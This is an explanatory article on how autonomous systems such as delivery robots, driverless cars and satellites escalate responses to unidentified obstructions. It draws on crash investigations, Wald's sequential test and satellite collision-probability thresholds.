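# Graduated response rules for autonomous systems facing unknown obstructions

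## What a graduated response rule is

A graduated response rule is a set of instructions for an autonomous system that meets an obstruction. It specifies what the system does first, what must be true before it does anything more severe, and when it must return to something milder. Shipping regulators, satellite operators, robot makers and armies all write such rules, mostly without using the name. People who deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) now need them too. The obstruction may be a fallen branch, a pedestrian, another machine or a file that the system has no permission to open. The hard cases are those where the system cannot tell what kind of obstruction it has met.

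Take a delivery robot, one of the wheeled boxes that carry food along city pavements. Late one evening it comes to a tarpaulin draped over a shape about as long as a person, lying right across its path. The shape does not move. It could be bags of sand from a building site, or it could be someone asleep. The robot's sensors can measure the shape and the gap beside it, but they cannot see through the tarpaulin. A sensible rule for this robot might look like this (the distances and times are only illustrative):

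| Step | What the robot does | What must be true first | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slows to a crawl | Something its software cannot classify lies in the path, within 8 metres | The robot's own software |
| 2 | Stops 2 metres short and sends a picture to a remote operator | The shape still covers the planned path | The robot's own software |
| 3 | Goes round slowly, or turns back and takes another street | There is a clear gap of a metre, or another route | The robot's own software |
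| 4 | Plays a short message asking whether anyone is there | There is no gap and no other route | The robot's own software |
| 5 | Moves to the edge of the pavement and waits | Twenty seconds pass without an answer, or someone answers | The remote operator, who decides what happens next |

### The parts of a response ladder

The table is a response ladder, and each row is a step. A trigger is the measured condition that permits or requires a step. "Within 8 metres and unclassified" is a usable trigger because the robot can measure it, which it can't do with "suspicious". The triggers below the top row are the conditions for escalating, and they are easy to write badly. A person asleep under a tarpaulin is no more dangerous after thirty seconds than after five, so elapsed time alone is a poor reason to do something harsher. In the table, it only leads to bringing in a human.

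One part, the step-down rule, does not fit in a row. If a passer-by pulls the tarpaulin away and reveals sandbags, or the sleeper gets up and leaves, the robot should return to step 1 and then to normal driving. Without this rule, the robot can only escalate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, includes an extreme version of this problem. Two states program their red lines directly into fleets of armed drones. One fleet crosses a line, the other attacks automatically, the attack crosses a deeper line, and so on. The scenario is fictional and is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but the mechanism requires only two sets of response rules in which each side's latest step triggers the other's next, and neither side has a condition for stepping down.

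The last step is the most severe action the system may take. For the delivery robot, this is waiting for a person. The table doesn't include driving over the tarpaulin, and the rule's author has to exclude it explicitly, because without a stated last step, a robot with an address to reach has no instruction for what to do when every other step has failed.

A graduated response rule must also specify who may authorise a step, since being able to take a step does not mean the robot is allowed to. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for governing robots in hospitals and warehouses, ties each authorisation to one robot, one class of task and one site, with a named person responsible. For software agents, *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends that the agent suspend an action and pass the decision to a human if a rule forbids the action outright, the action is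 irreversible, or the agent's reasoning leaves real doubt about whether the action is allowed. The agent's message must then contain the intended action, the rule that stopped it and the agent's reasoning. The same information would help a robot's operator, who could not tell what the robot needs from a picture of a tarpaulin alone.

Eide and Holt also publish a ladder that a robot must follow after any exception. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. A robot that recovers by luck, without following the steps, loses marks on a "fallback integrity" score, and it needs at least 98% on that score before it can work under full authorisation. They present the figures as proposals that still need evidence from real deployments. The order is good in that the robot withdraws before it waits, but "any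 exception" is a very broad trigger, and the list is more a fixed sequence than a set of choices. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies operations research to AI systems, also calls for specifying what the operator measures, what counts as out of control, and what action follows. It treats the fallback as a way of operating that somebody designs in advance, whereas many organisations would leave it to whoever is on shift.

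### Bearing the cost or imposing it

Almost every step in the tarpaulin ladder burdens the robot's owner, not whoever is under the tarpaulin, because the robot slows, stops or takes a detour and arrives late. Ladders of this kind are usual for satellites and driverless cars. In a second kind, the system acts on the other party by warning it, blocking it or using force, as in the rules that armed forces follow towards unidentified ships and aircraft. Many real ladders start with steps of one kind and end with steps of the other.

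*Self-Defense* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case that distinguishes the two. A man under attack can save himself either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which would break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which would break his own arm. A broken leg is worse than a broken arm, yet it seems that he may push. One influential explanation is that the attacker is to blame for the situation, so harm to the attacker counts for less.

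That explanation does not apply to the delivery robot, because a person lying under a tarpaulin is not responsible for a late dinner and the robot cannot suffer a broken arm. An unidentified party is whoever or whatever is behind an obstruction, when its kind, purpose or authority is unknown. A system facing one should start with steps that burden the system itself, and it needs a positive reason, beyond the obstruction being in the way, before it takes a step that burdens the other party.

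The families overlap, because a robot that stops can become an obstacle to other people. Observers for *Robots Among Us*, a study of pavement delivery robots, saw the robots stop often and people move around them or change direction. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) mentions a video of a robot blocking a fire truck on call in Hollywood. In Miami, a train hit a delivery robot that had stalled on the tracks, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. The robot's operator, Coco, blamed a hardware failure, so the stop didn't result from a rule, but the case still shows why a rule that requires a robot to stop also needs to specify where.

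Requests are among the mildest responses that impose on other people. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* drew on 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments. Its suggestions include better ways for a robot to negotiate a path with several people at once and to signal its limits so that someone will help. Asking a stranger to move a bin takes only a few seconds of their time, so a rule can reasonably allow it early.

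### Necessity and proportionality

A step must pass two tests, necessity and proportionality, or it is too severe. It fails necessity if a milder step would work. Even when nothing milder would work, it fails proportionality if the harm it causes is excessive for what it prevents.

Necessity and proportionality are separate tests, and a step can pass one and fail the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a woman who is about to slap another over some spilled tomato juice, where the victim's only means of defence is a flamethrower. Using the flamethrower is necessary to prevent the slap, but it would still be plainly wrong because the harm is out of proportion to the threat. In another case, someone can stop a would-be killer either by killing him or by breaking his arm. Killing him is proportionate to the threat but unnecessary, because breaking his arm would also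 stop him.

The delivery robot can fail either test. If the tarpaulin fills the whole width of the pavement and there is no other street, driving over its edge may be the only way to deliver the meal. The step then passes the necessity test but fails proportionality, because it could crush someone's hand and the benefit is a hot dinner. If there is a clear gap, sounding a horn fails the necessity test, even though it would do a sleeper little harm. A step more severe than the situation calls for is an over-response. The opposite error is under-response. If the person under the tarpaulin is ill, a robot that drives round without telling anyone does no harm but does too little, which is why the picture goes to the operator at step 2.

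Whether a milder option "would work" is a matter of probability. If killing the attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, most people would call the killing necessary. If breaking his arm had a 70% chance, they might not. A milder option counts as an alternative only if the defender has it and has some evidence of having it.

That last condition is awkward for designers. The encyclopedia describes a victim who destroys his own Taser and can then protect himself only with a gun. He seems unlikely to satisfy necessity, and much the same seems true of someone who leaves his Taser at home on a day when he expects an attack. A company does something similar when it ships a robot with no loudspeaker and no link to an operator, because its own choice may leave the robot with no milder step to take.

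How much harm is justified also depends on who suffers it. Harming an innocent bystander requires a benefit considerably larger than the harm. A defender, however, may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatened. Since an unidentified party could be either, a system following a cautious rule treats it as a bystander until there is evidence otherwise. Defining "excessive" so that a program can check it is a separate and harder problem.

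### Three things the system may not know

"Unidentified" covers three different gaps in knowledge, and each needs a different response.

In the tarpaulin example, the system doesn't know what the object is. More information helps, so the useful early steps are those that gather it, such as slowing down, turning on a light, looking from another angle, or asking.

A robot may correctly identify a child on a scooter and still be unable to predict what the child will do next. Distance, time, and movement that the child can predict all help, while a better image adds little.

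The remaining unknown is whether the other party has a right to be there, which no sensor can determine. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots when she met them. Marvin is clearly a person and her behavior is largely predictable, but only people with authority can decide whether she may block the robots. The robot's best step, waiting or going round, is the same whatever they decide.

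Rules go wrong when they treat a guess about one unknown as knowledge about another. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a homeowner who has seen news of an escaped murderer finds the murderer's innocent twin on the doorstep, hoping to use the telephone, and takes aim. The homeowner has mistaken the visitor's identity and inferred the visitor's purpose from that mistake. Purpose can also be impossible to observe, since someone who blocks the exit from a burning building out of malice may stand in exactly the same place as someone who blocks it by accident. Most people think it wrong to harm the innocent one, but a machine that detects only a body in a doorway cannot tell them apart.

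### Kinds of obstruction

An obstruction can be an object, a person or, increasingly, another machine, including a copy of the system itself. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco robots left their station, all rerouted at the same moment and clogged the pavement, which the company attributed to a deployment error. Identical robots with the same response ladder will tend to take the same step together, and if that step is to wait for another robot to move, they will all stay where they are.

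An obstruction can also be a closed place with nothing solid in it. NBC News' *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) describes a robot that wandered into a police operation while making a delivery in Arizona. Sierra Daily News reports that California's regulations let local emergency officials send the makers of driverless cars a temporary "do not enter" zone. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, even though a car's cameras may show only open road.

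For software, an obstruction is usually a refused permission, such as a locked file, a rejected password or a request that someone has turned down. Robots can be refused permission too. In an example from Eide and Holt, a care-home resident tells a robot to hand over some insulin. Nothing physical blocks the robot, and it may be able to fetch the insulin, but giving medicine is outside its authority. It should therefore decline, call the nursing staff and record what happened, without distressing the resident.

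### Why one fixed response fails

A single response, such as "always stop", would be much easier to write and check than a graduated rule. But while stopping to ask for help is safe for one car, whether it is safe for a whole fleet at once depends on how many people are available to answer. A power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025 showed the problem. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by the driverless taxi company Waymo, explained that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going on. Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in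 the city, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised a worse possibility, in which hundreds of stopped cars block the emergency services during an earthquake or fire.

"Always continue" fails more visibly. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video of the car edging towards an opening and hesitating before officers close the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series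 Of Incidents* that Waymo had already reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in a June recall. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. Its cars don't follow a rule of always continuing, but they behaved as if they did on those two days because the trigger for their ladder of responses didn't fire.

Reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That changes the condition for going further in one identified situation. A general instruction to hesitate less at anything unclear would also have cleared the junctions, but it would have sent more cars into closed lanes.

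## Reacting before the obstruction has been identified

A delivery robot that has stopped two metres short of a tarpaulin can keep examining it indefinitely, because neither is moving. A car at 45 mph has a few seconds, and the longer its software takes to identify what lies ahead, the less time remains for braking. Designers of graduated response rules therefore have to decide early how long the system may keep looking before it acts.

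### The time budget

A first estimate of how long a car can spend looking at an obstruction before it must brake needs only the distance to the obstruction, the car's speed and its braking rate. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. Subtracting this distance, and the distance the car covers while the brakes take hold, from the distance to the obstruction leaves how far the car can travel before braking. Dividing that by the speed gives the time available.

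Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) when its sensors detect something stationary 100 metres ahead, five seconds away at that speed. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, during which the car travels 6 metres. A hard stop, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes about 29 metres, which leaves 65 metres, or 3.3 seconds, to identify the obstruction before braking. A gentle stop, at 2.5 metres per second squared, takes 80 metres and leaves only 0.7 seconds.

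| Speed | Time to contact | Looking time before a gentle stop | Looking time before a hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 10 s | 7.7 s | 9.0 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 5 s | 0.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 3.3 s | None: a gentle stop needs 180 m | 0.9 s |

The mildest response has to start earliest. If a car travelling at 45 mph does nothing for the two seconds its software needs to identify an object, it can no longer stop gently and has to brake hard. Hard braking is then necessary, but only because the system waited, just as a self-defence victim who left his Taser at home may need to use a more harmful weapon. At freeway speed, the car cannot stop gently within 100 metres even if it brakes immediately, so the designer has to fit longer-range sensors or make the car drive more slowly.

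Slowing down also gives a car more time to look. If it slows while still unsure what the obstruction is, it gets closer to the case in the top row of the table, where it has several seconds to spare.

### Wald's test: when there is enough evidence

The time budget sets the latest moment to act, but not how much evidence should justify acting sooner or dismissing the object and driving on. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem for uses such as checking factory goods one at a time. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which the investigator first sets an acceptable risk for each wrong choice, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose.

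The procedure described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, which here can be "debris" and "person". After each observation, the software divides the probability of that observation if the object is a person by its probability if the object is debris. It multiplies these ratios together as observations arrive. The software classifies the object as a person if the running product reaches an upper limit B, classifies it as debris if the product falls to a lower limit A, and takes another observation if the product is between the two.

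The limits A (lower) and B (upper) follow from the tolerable chance α of a false alarm (debris taken for a person) and the tolerable chance β of a miss (a person taken for debris). Every run that ends at the upper limit consists of observations at least B times as probable for a person as for debris. The total chance of ending there is therefore at least B times as large for a person (1 − β) as for debris (α). That gives B ≈ (1 − β)/α, and the same reasoning at the lower limit gives A ≈ β/(1 − α).

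To put numbers on it, suppose the camera software returns "person-like" for 80% of looks at a person and 20% of looks at debris. Each person-like reading then multiplies the product by four, and each of the others divides it by four. A designer who tolerates 5% false alarms but only 0.1% misses gets an upper limit of about 20 and a lower limit of about 1/950. Two person-like readings in a row give 16, which isn't enough, and three give 64. Going the other way takes five. The whole test reduces to a tally: conclude "person" when person-like readings lead by three, and "debris" when they trail by five. (Because 64 overshoots 20, the real false-alarm rate is about 1.6%.)

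On average, this tally takes five readings to decide that the obstruction is a person and about eight to decide that it is debris. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this kind of test often needs half as many observations or fewer, compared with a test that uses a fixed number.

At four readings a second, five readings take 1.25 seconds and eight take two. For the car at 45 mph, both averages fall after the deadline for a gentle stop but before the deadline for a hard one. Wald's test has no time limit, though, and while it eventually ends, a particular run can continue well past the point where braking would help. The designer therefore has to add a deadline and a default action. If the designer has already judged a miss to be fifty times less tolerable than a false alarm,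 the default should be to brake.

Two of the test's assumptions cause problems on a road, and the first is that the observations are independent. Successive frames from one camera share the same glare and shadow, so ten frames provide much less information than ten independent observations. Software that combines them as if they were independent will calculate a high confidence too soon.

The other assumption is that the object is one of the two things on the list. Suppose the object is a person half hidden behind a loaded bicycle, and it reads as person-like half the time. The tally then drifts in neither direction. The test takes 15 readings on average, or nearly four seconds, which is too late for a hard stop, and three times in eight it dismisses the object as debris. For cases between the two hypotheses, Wald's test can take longer on average than a test of fixed length. Gary Lorden's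 variant runs two tests at once, each comparing one of the original hypotheses with a value in between, and stops when either finishes. This shortens the worst average wait, but the variant can still only return an answer that is on the list.

### Tempe, 2018: a new object every second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had recorded.

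| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
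| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane, too late to steer round; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
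| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The human operator turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked the woman for the last 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software mishandled the tracking data. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and started again. It also assigned no goal to an "unknown" object, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. As a result, the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

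Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When a situation called for emergency braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

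The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and the NTSB calculated that a driver could have waited 3.5 seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time. The NTSB seems to have subtracted 2.1 from the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact. This is cautious, because a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. Calculated by distance, as in the budget above, the margin was more than four seconds.

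A mild response would probably have been enough too. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. Gentle braking from there, at 2.5 metres per second squared, would have brought it to the crossing point at around 12 mph and nearly two seconds later than it actually arrived. In that extra time, someone at walking pace would have gone another two and a half metres. Volvo's simulations of its factory-fitted braking system, which Uber had switched off, support this. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because she had time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, ran the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy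 or hit it at a much lower speed.

A response ladder should use an object's position and motion to trigger the early steps, and its identity, once known, to refine them. If something is moving towards the car's lane, the car should slow down whatever the object's current label, and the system should keep the object's track when the label changes. Uber rewrote its software along these lines. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block, stopped holding back the brakes, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. The last two changes help even when the car reacts very late. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was 22 metres away when the emergency began, and braking from that moment under Uber's revised limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph.

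Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the value of tracking, since the new software also classified her correctly, which the old software never did.

### San Francisco, 2023: when the position is wrong

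A rule that relies on position needs to cover the case where the position is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

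Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

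Pulling over after a minor knock is normally helpful because it clears the lane. It is also one way to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state a driverless car is meant to enter when it can't continue its trip. In this case it was the most dangerous step available, and it was appropriate only if the software had located the woman correctly. A safer rule would keep the car where it is after contact with something it can't locate, until a person has checked. The stopped car would block a lane. Blocked lanes were a serious problem when a power cut stranded many Waymo cars at once, but collisions are rare enough to make the blockages from this rule tolerable.

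California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using outside reports that Cruise commissioned, writes that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut 24% of its workforce.

### Freeways, 2026: when nothing is in the way

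This rule is harder to apply to Waymo's trouble on freeways, because a closed lane can be physically empty. A car that reacts to whatever is in its path or moving towards it has nothing to react to between two rows of cones.

The November incursions near Burlingame followed similar ones in the spring. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to a letter from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). After the November incidents, California's Department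 of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" despite the corrective measures (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the earlier incursions, which could occur separately or together: the software put too much weight on avoiding some other danger on the freeway, or it didn't recognise the closure at all. A car that fails to recognise a closure needs a better trigger. If it enters a closure because it is avoiding something else, its trigger may be fine, and the fault is in how the software ranks dangers. A ladder written for a single obstruction doesn't cover the second case, so its author should state what the car does when avoiding one hazard leads it into another.

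NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall, in which cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads "may slow but not stop". The rule drawn from Tempe could easily produce this kind of under-response. Slowing for something unidentified is a good early step, but the ladder also needs a condition for stopping if the doubt remains as the car gets closer.

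The car that tried to get past the highway patrol on 6 November shows another limit. Software that uses only position and motion cannot distinguish police cars holding back traffic from other slow vehicles with a gap beside them, which it would ordinarily overtake. The correct response depends on recognizing the police and their authority to hold traffic. Waymo filed two more recalls that month, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person is directing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the remedy for closed lanes was still in development.

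Where cones, signs or flashing lights are the only evidence, the equivalent of an early step is to react to the scene being unusual. Before it has determined whether it is in a construction zone, a car could slow down and ask a remote operator for help if its map shows an open lane but it detects cones, or if every other driver has left its lane.

The 2026 recalls give counts, but no rate, for how often driverless cars miss an unfamiliar scene. The April and May incursions total 13, and calculating a rate would also require the number of closures that the cars met and handled properly. Waymo's crash record is much better documented. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence about driving in general, but rare scenes contribute few of those miles, so a car could be very safe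 on average and still be unreliable at closures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so many of the miles belong to versions no longer on the road. As a condition of return, California requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### What early reactions cost

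Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, even though its remedy was bad. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may make technical sense in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable. Needless braking can also hurt people. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The investigators don't attribute these to false alarms, but they do show that the people likely to be hurt by a sudden stop are those in the test car and the vehicle behind it.

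The danger a false alarm poses to the driver behind depends heavily on which step of the response it triggers. Suppose a car traveling at 45 mph brakes hard to a stop for a plastic bag. A driver following one second behind, who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes equally hard, will hit it. If the car brakes gently instead, the same driver has plenty of room.

False alarms will also far outnumber real ones, because most unidentified things on a road are harmless. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 unclassified objects, ten of which are people. With the tally described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% produces about 160 needless reactions and at most ten justified ones. If the needless reactions were hard stops, they would be intolerable, and engineers would soon be under pressure to add something like Uber's one-second delay.

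Each step can have its own threshold. The car could ease off once person-like readings outnumber the others by one. About a quarter of the harmless objects, some 2,500, would then slow a car down, and at five seconds each the total delay across the fleet would be about three and a half hours. The car would still brake hard only if the lead reached three or the deadline arrived before the question was settled. The step-down rule would return the car to normal speed once person-like readings trailed by five. These numbers are invented, but the structure should carry over to real sensors if someone has measured their error rates.

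Uber's experience after the crash is mildly reassuring. The company shortened the delay in stages, testing as it went, then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. By then, however, it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car has so much time to observe an obstruction that it should seldom need to brake hard. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph, and even weaker evidence for freeway driving.

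This reasoning assumes that the early step mainly affects the system that takes it. A vehicle that slows for a plastic bag loses a few seconds. But the later steps armed forces take can kill, and if they act on position and motion before identifying what is there, they can shoot the wrong party.

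## How satellite operators choose the risk at which to act

Most satellite operators act when the chance of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Their circumstances have allowed them to settle on a numerical trigger, which few other writers of response rules have done. Operators rarely need to identify an object before avoiding it, because hitting either a dead rocket stage or a working satellite would be ruinous. Moving a satellite uses only a little fuel and some working time. Operators also usually have days to react, whereas a car has seconds.

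### From warning to manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Every eight hours, a squadron of the US Space Force compares the predicted paths of working satellites with a catalogue of tracked objects. If an object will pass through a set volume around a satellite, the operator receives a message with the time of closest approach, the expected positions of both objects, and the likely error in each. An operator may receive hundreds of these messages a week for a single satellite in low orbit, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026). Automatic filtering leaves about two that a person has to assess.

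Under NASA's collision-avoidance handbook (2026), the operator then calculates the probability of collision and checks whether the data are good enough to act on, since a manoeuvre based on a bad prediction can increase the risk. The operator decides at the "commitment point", the last moment that leaves enough time to plan and carry out a manoeuvre. If the probability is above 1 in 10,000 at that point, the operator plans a new path that lowers it to about 3 in a million. The operator must also submit the new path for screening, because avoiding one object can put the satellite in the way of another. Screening can take up to 16 hours if the file just misses a run.

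An operator who acts early can use a smaller manoeuvre. A push along the orbit changes how long each lap takes, so the satellite drifts further from its old position with every lap, and a push made a day ahead can be about half as strong as one made twelve hours ahead. But most alarms turn out not to need action as new tracking data arrive. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, examined about 11,000 past conjunctions of twelve NASA satellites. Among those with poor position data, 59 had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 three days ahead, and only 33 did one day ahead. An operator who waited the extra two days would have avoided nearly half of the manoeuvres, but the others would have had to be larger. The handbook gives no formula for this choice and notes that it often depends on staffing.

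### Calculating the probability

Two objects in a conjunction usually pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight lines. The calculation can therefore ignore the direction of travel and use the flat plane across it. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, so that they collide if their centres pass within R of each other. Let x and y be the two components of the predicted miss, and sx and sy the combined position errors (standard deviations) in those directions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability density at zero separation is

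1/(2π·sx·sy) × exp(−½(x²/sx² + y²/sy²))

When R is small compared with the errors, the density hardly changes across the collision disc, so multiplying it by the disc's area, πR², gives the probability of collision:

P ≈ R²/(2·sx·sy) × exp(−½(x²/sx² + y²/sy²))

The fraction at the front shrinks as the errors grow, because the same total probability covers a wider area. The exponential depends on the ratio of the predicted miss to the errors. For a combined radius of 10 metres, a predicted miss of 200 metres along one axis and errors of 100 metres in both directions, the collision probability is about 1 in 1,500, and the operator should move the satellite.

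### Where the trigger comes from

Suppose a manoeuvre costs C and a collision would cost L. Doing nothing costs P × L on average. If moving removes almost all the risk, it is worthwhile when P × L is greater than C, or

P > C/L

The trigger is the cost of a manoeuvre (C) divided by the loss from a collision (L). A trigger of 1 in 10,000 therefore suits an operator for whom a collision costs 10,000 times as much as a manoeuvre, say $50 million against $5,000. If the manoeuvre reduces the collision probability from P to P′ without eliminating it, the condition for acting becomes P − P′ > C/L.

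Some operators depart from the usual trigger because a collision would do less harm or because moving is easier. NASA's handbook allows a trigger ten times looser for collisions that would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces, if an operator has more conjunctions than it can handle. The looser trigger makes sense because the loss would be smaller. For the International Space Station, a presentation from NASA's Johnson Space Center gives two tiers. Above 1 in 100,000 the station moves if that is convenient, and above 1 in 10,000 it always moves if it can. The lower trigger makes sense because the station acts on it only when moving is convenient. If the station cannot move in the higher tier, the crew shelter in the Soyuz capsule, which reduces the loss from a collision but not its probability. Someone writing a response ladder for another system could also look for steps that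 reduce the loss.

The losses from maneuvering and from a collision are both hard to measure. *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (2025) measures the loss from maneuvering as the change in speed needed to bring the collision probability below a threshold. That covers fuel, but not lost observations or the chance that a thruster sticks. The loss from a collision should include the harm that debris would do to other operators' satellites, and an operator that counts only its own losses will set its trigger too high. Probably no one derived the trigger of 1 in 10,000 from estimates of these losses. The handbook defends it as a number on which operators have converged, and which has given "a sustainable balance between safety and mission impact".

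### When worse data make the risk look smaller

The formula has an awkward property. Keep the combined radius at 10 metres and the predicted miss at 200 metres, and change only the position error, which is the same in both directions:

| Position error | Probability of collision | Response at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | About 1 in 150,000 | Stay |
| 100 m | About 1 in 1,500 | Move |
| 141 m | About 1 in 1,100 | Move |
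| 500 m | About 1 in 5,400 | Move |
| 2,000 m | About 1 in 80,000 | Stay |

The collision probability peaks at about 9 in 10,000, when the position error equals the miss distance divided by √2, and then falls as the error grows. Engineers call this fall dilution. With an error of 50 metres, the operator leaves the satellite on its course because the data show that the objects will miss, whereas with an error of 2,000 metres the operator does so because the data show very little. Hejduk and colleagues compare this with two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, they are certainly not side by side, but if we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, we can say without checking only that they are probably not side by side.

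Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution stems from a more basic problem, which is that probabilities must add up to one, so any belief not assigned to "collision" is assigned to "no collision". Position errors in orbit are commonly ten times the objects' combined radius. With an error of that size, the calculated collision probability cannot exceed 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety even when the objects are heading straight for each other.

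Their theorem generalises this to almost any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution for a fixed unknown quantity. A tiny region around the true value receives hardly any probability, so the false statement "the value lies outside this region" receives nearly all of it. Shrinking the region can bring the probability of the false statement as close to 1 as one likes, for nearly every set of data. They call this false confidence. The theorem only proves that such statements exist, but "these two satellites will not collide" is close to being one of them.

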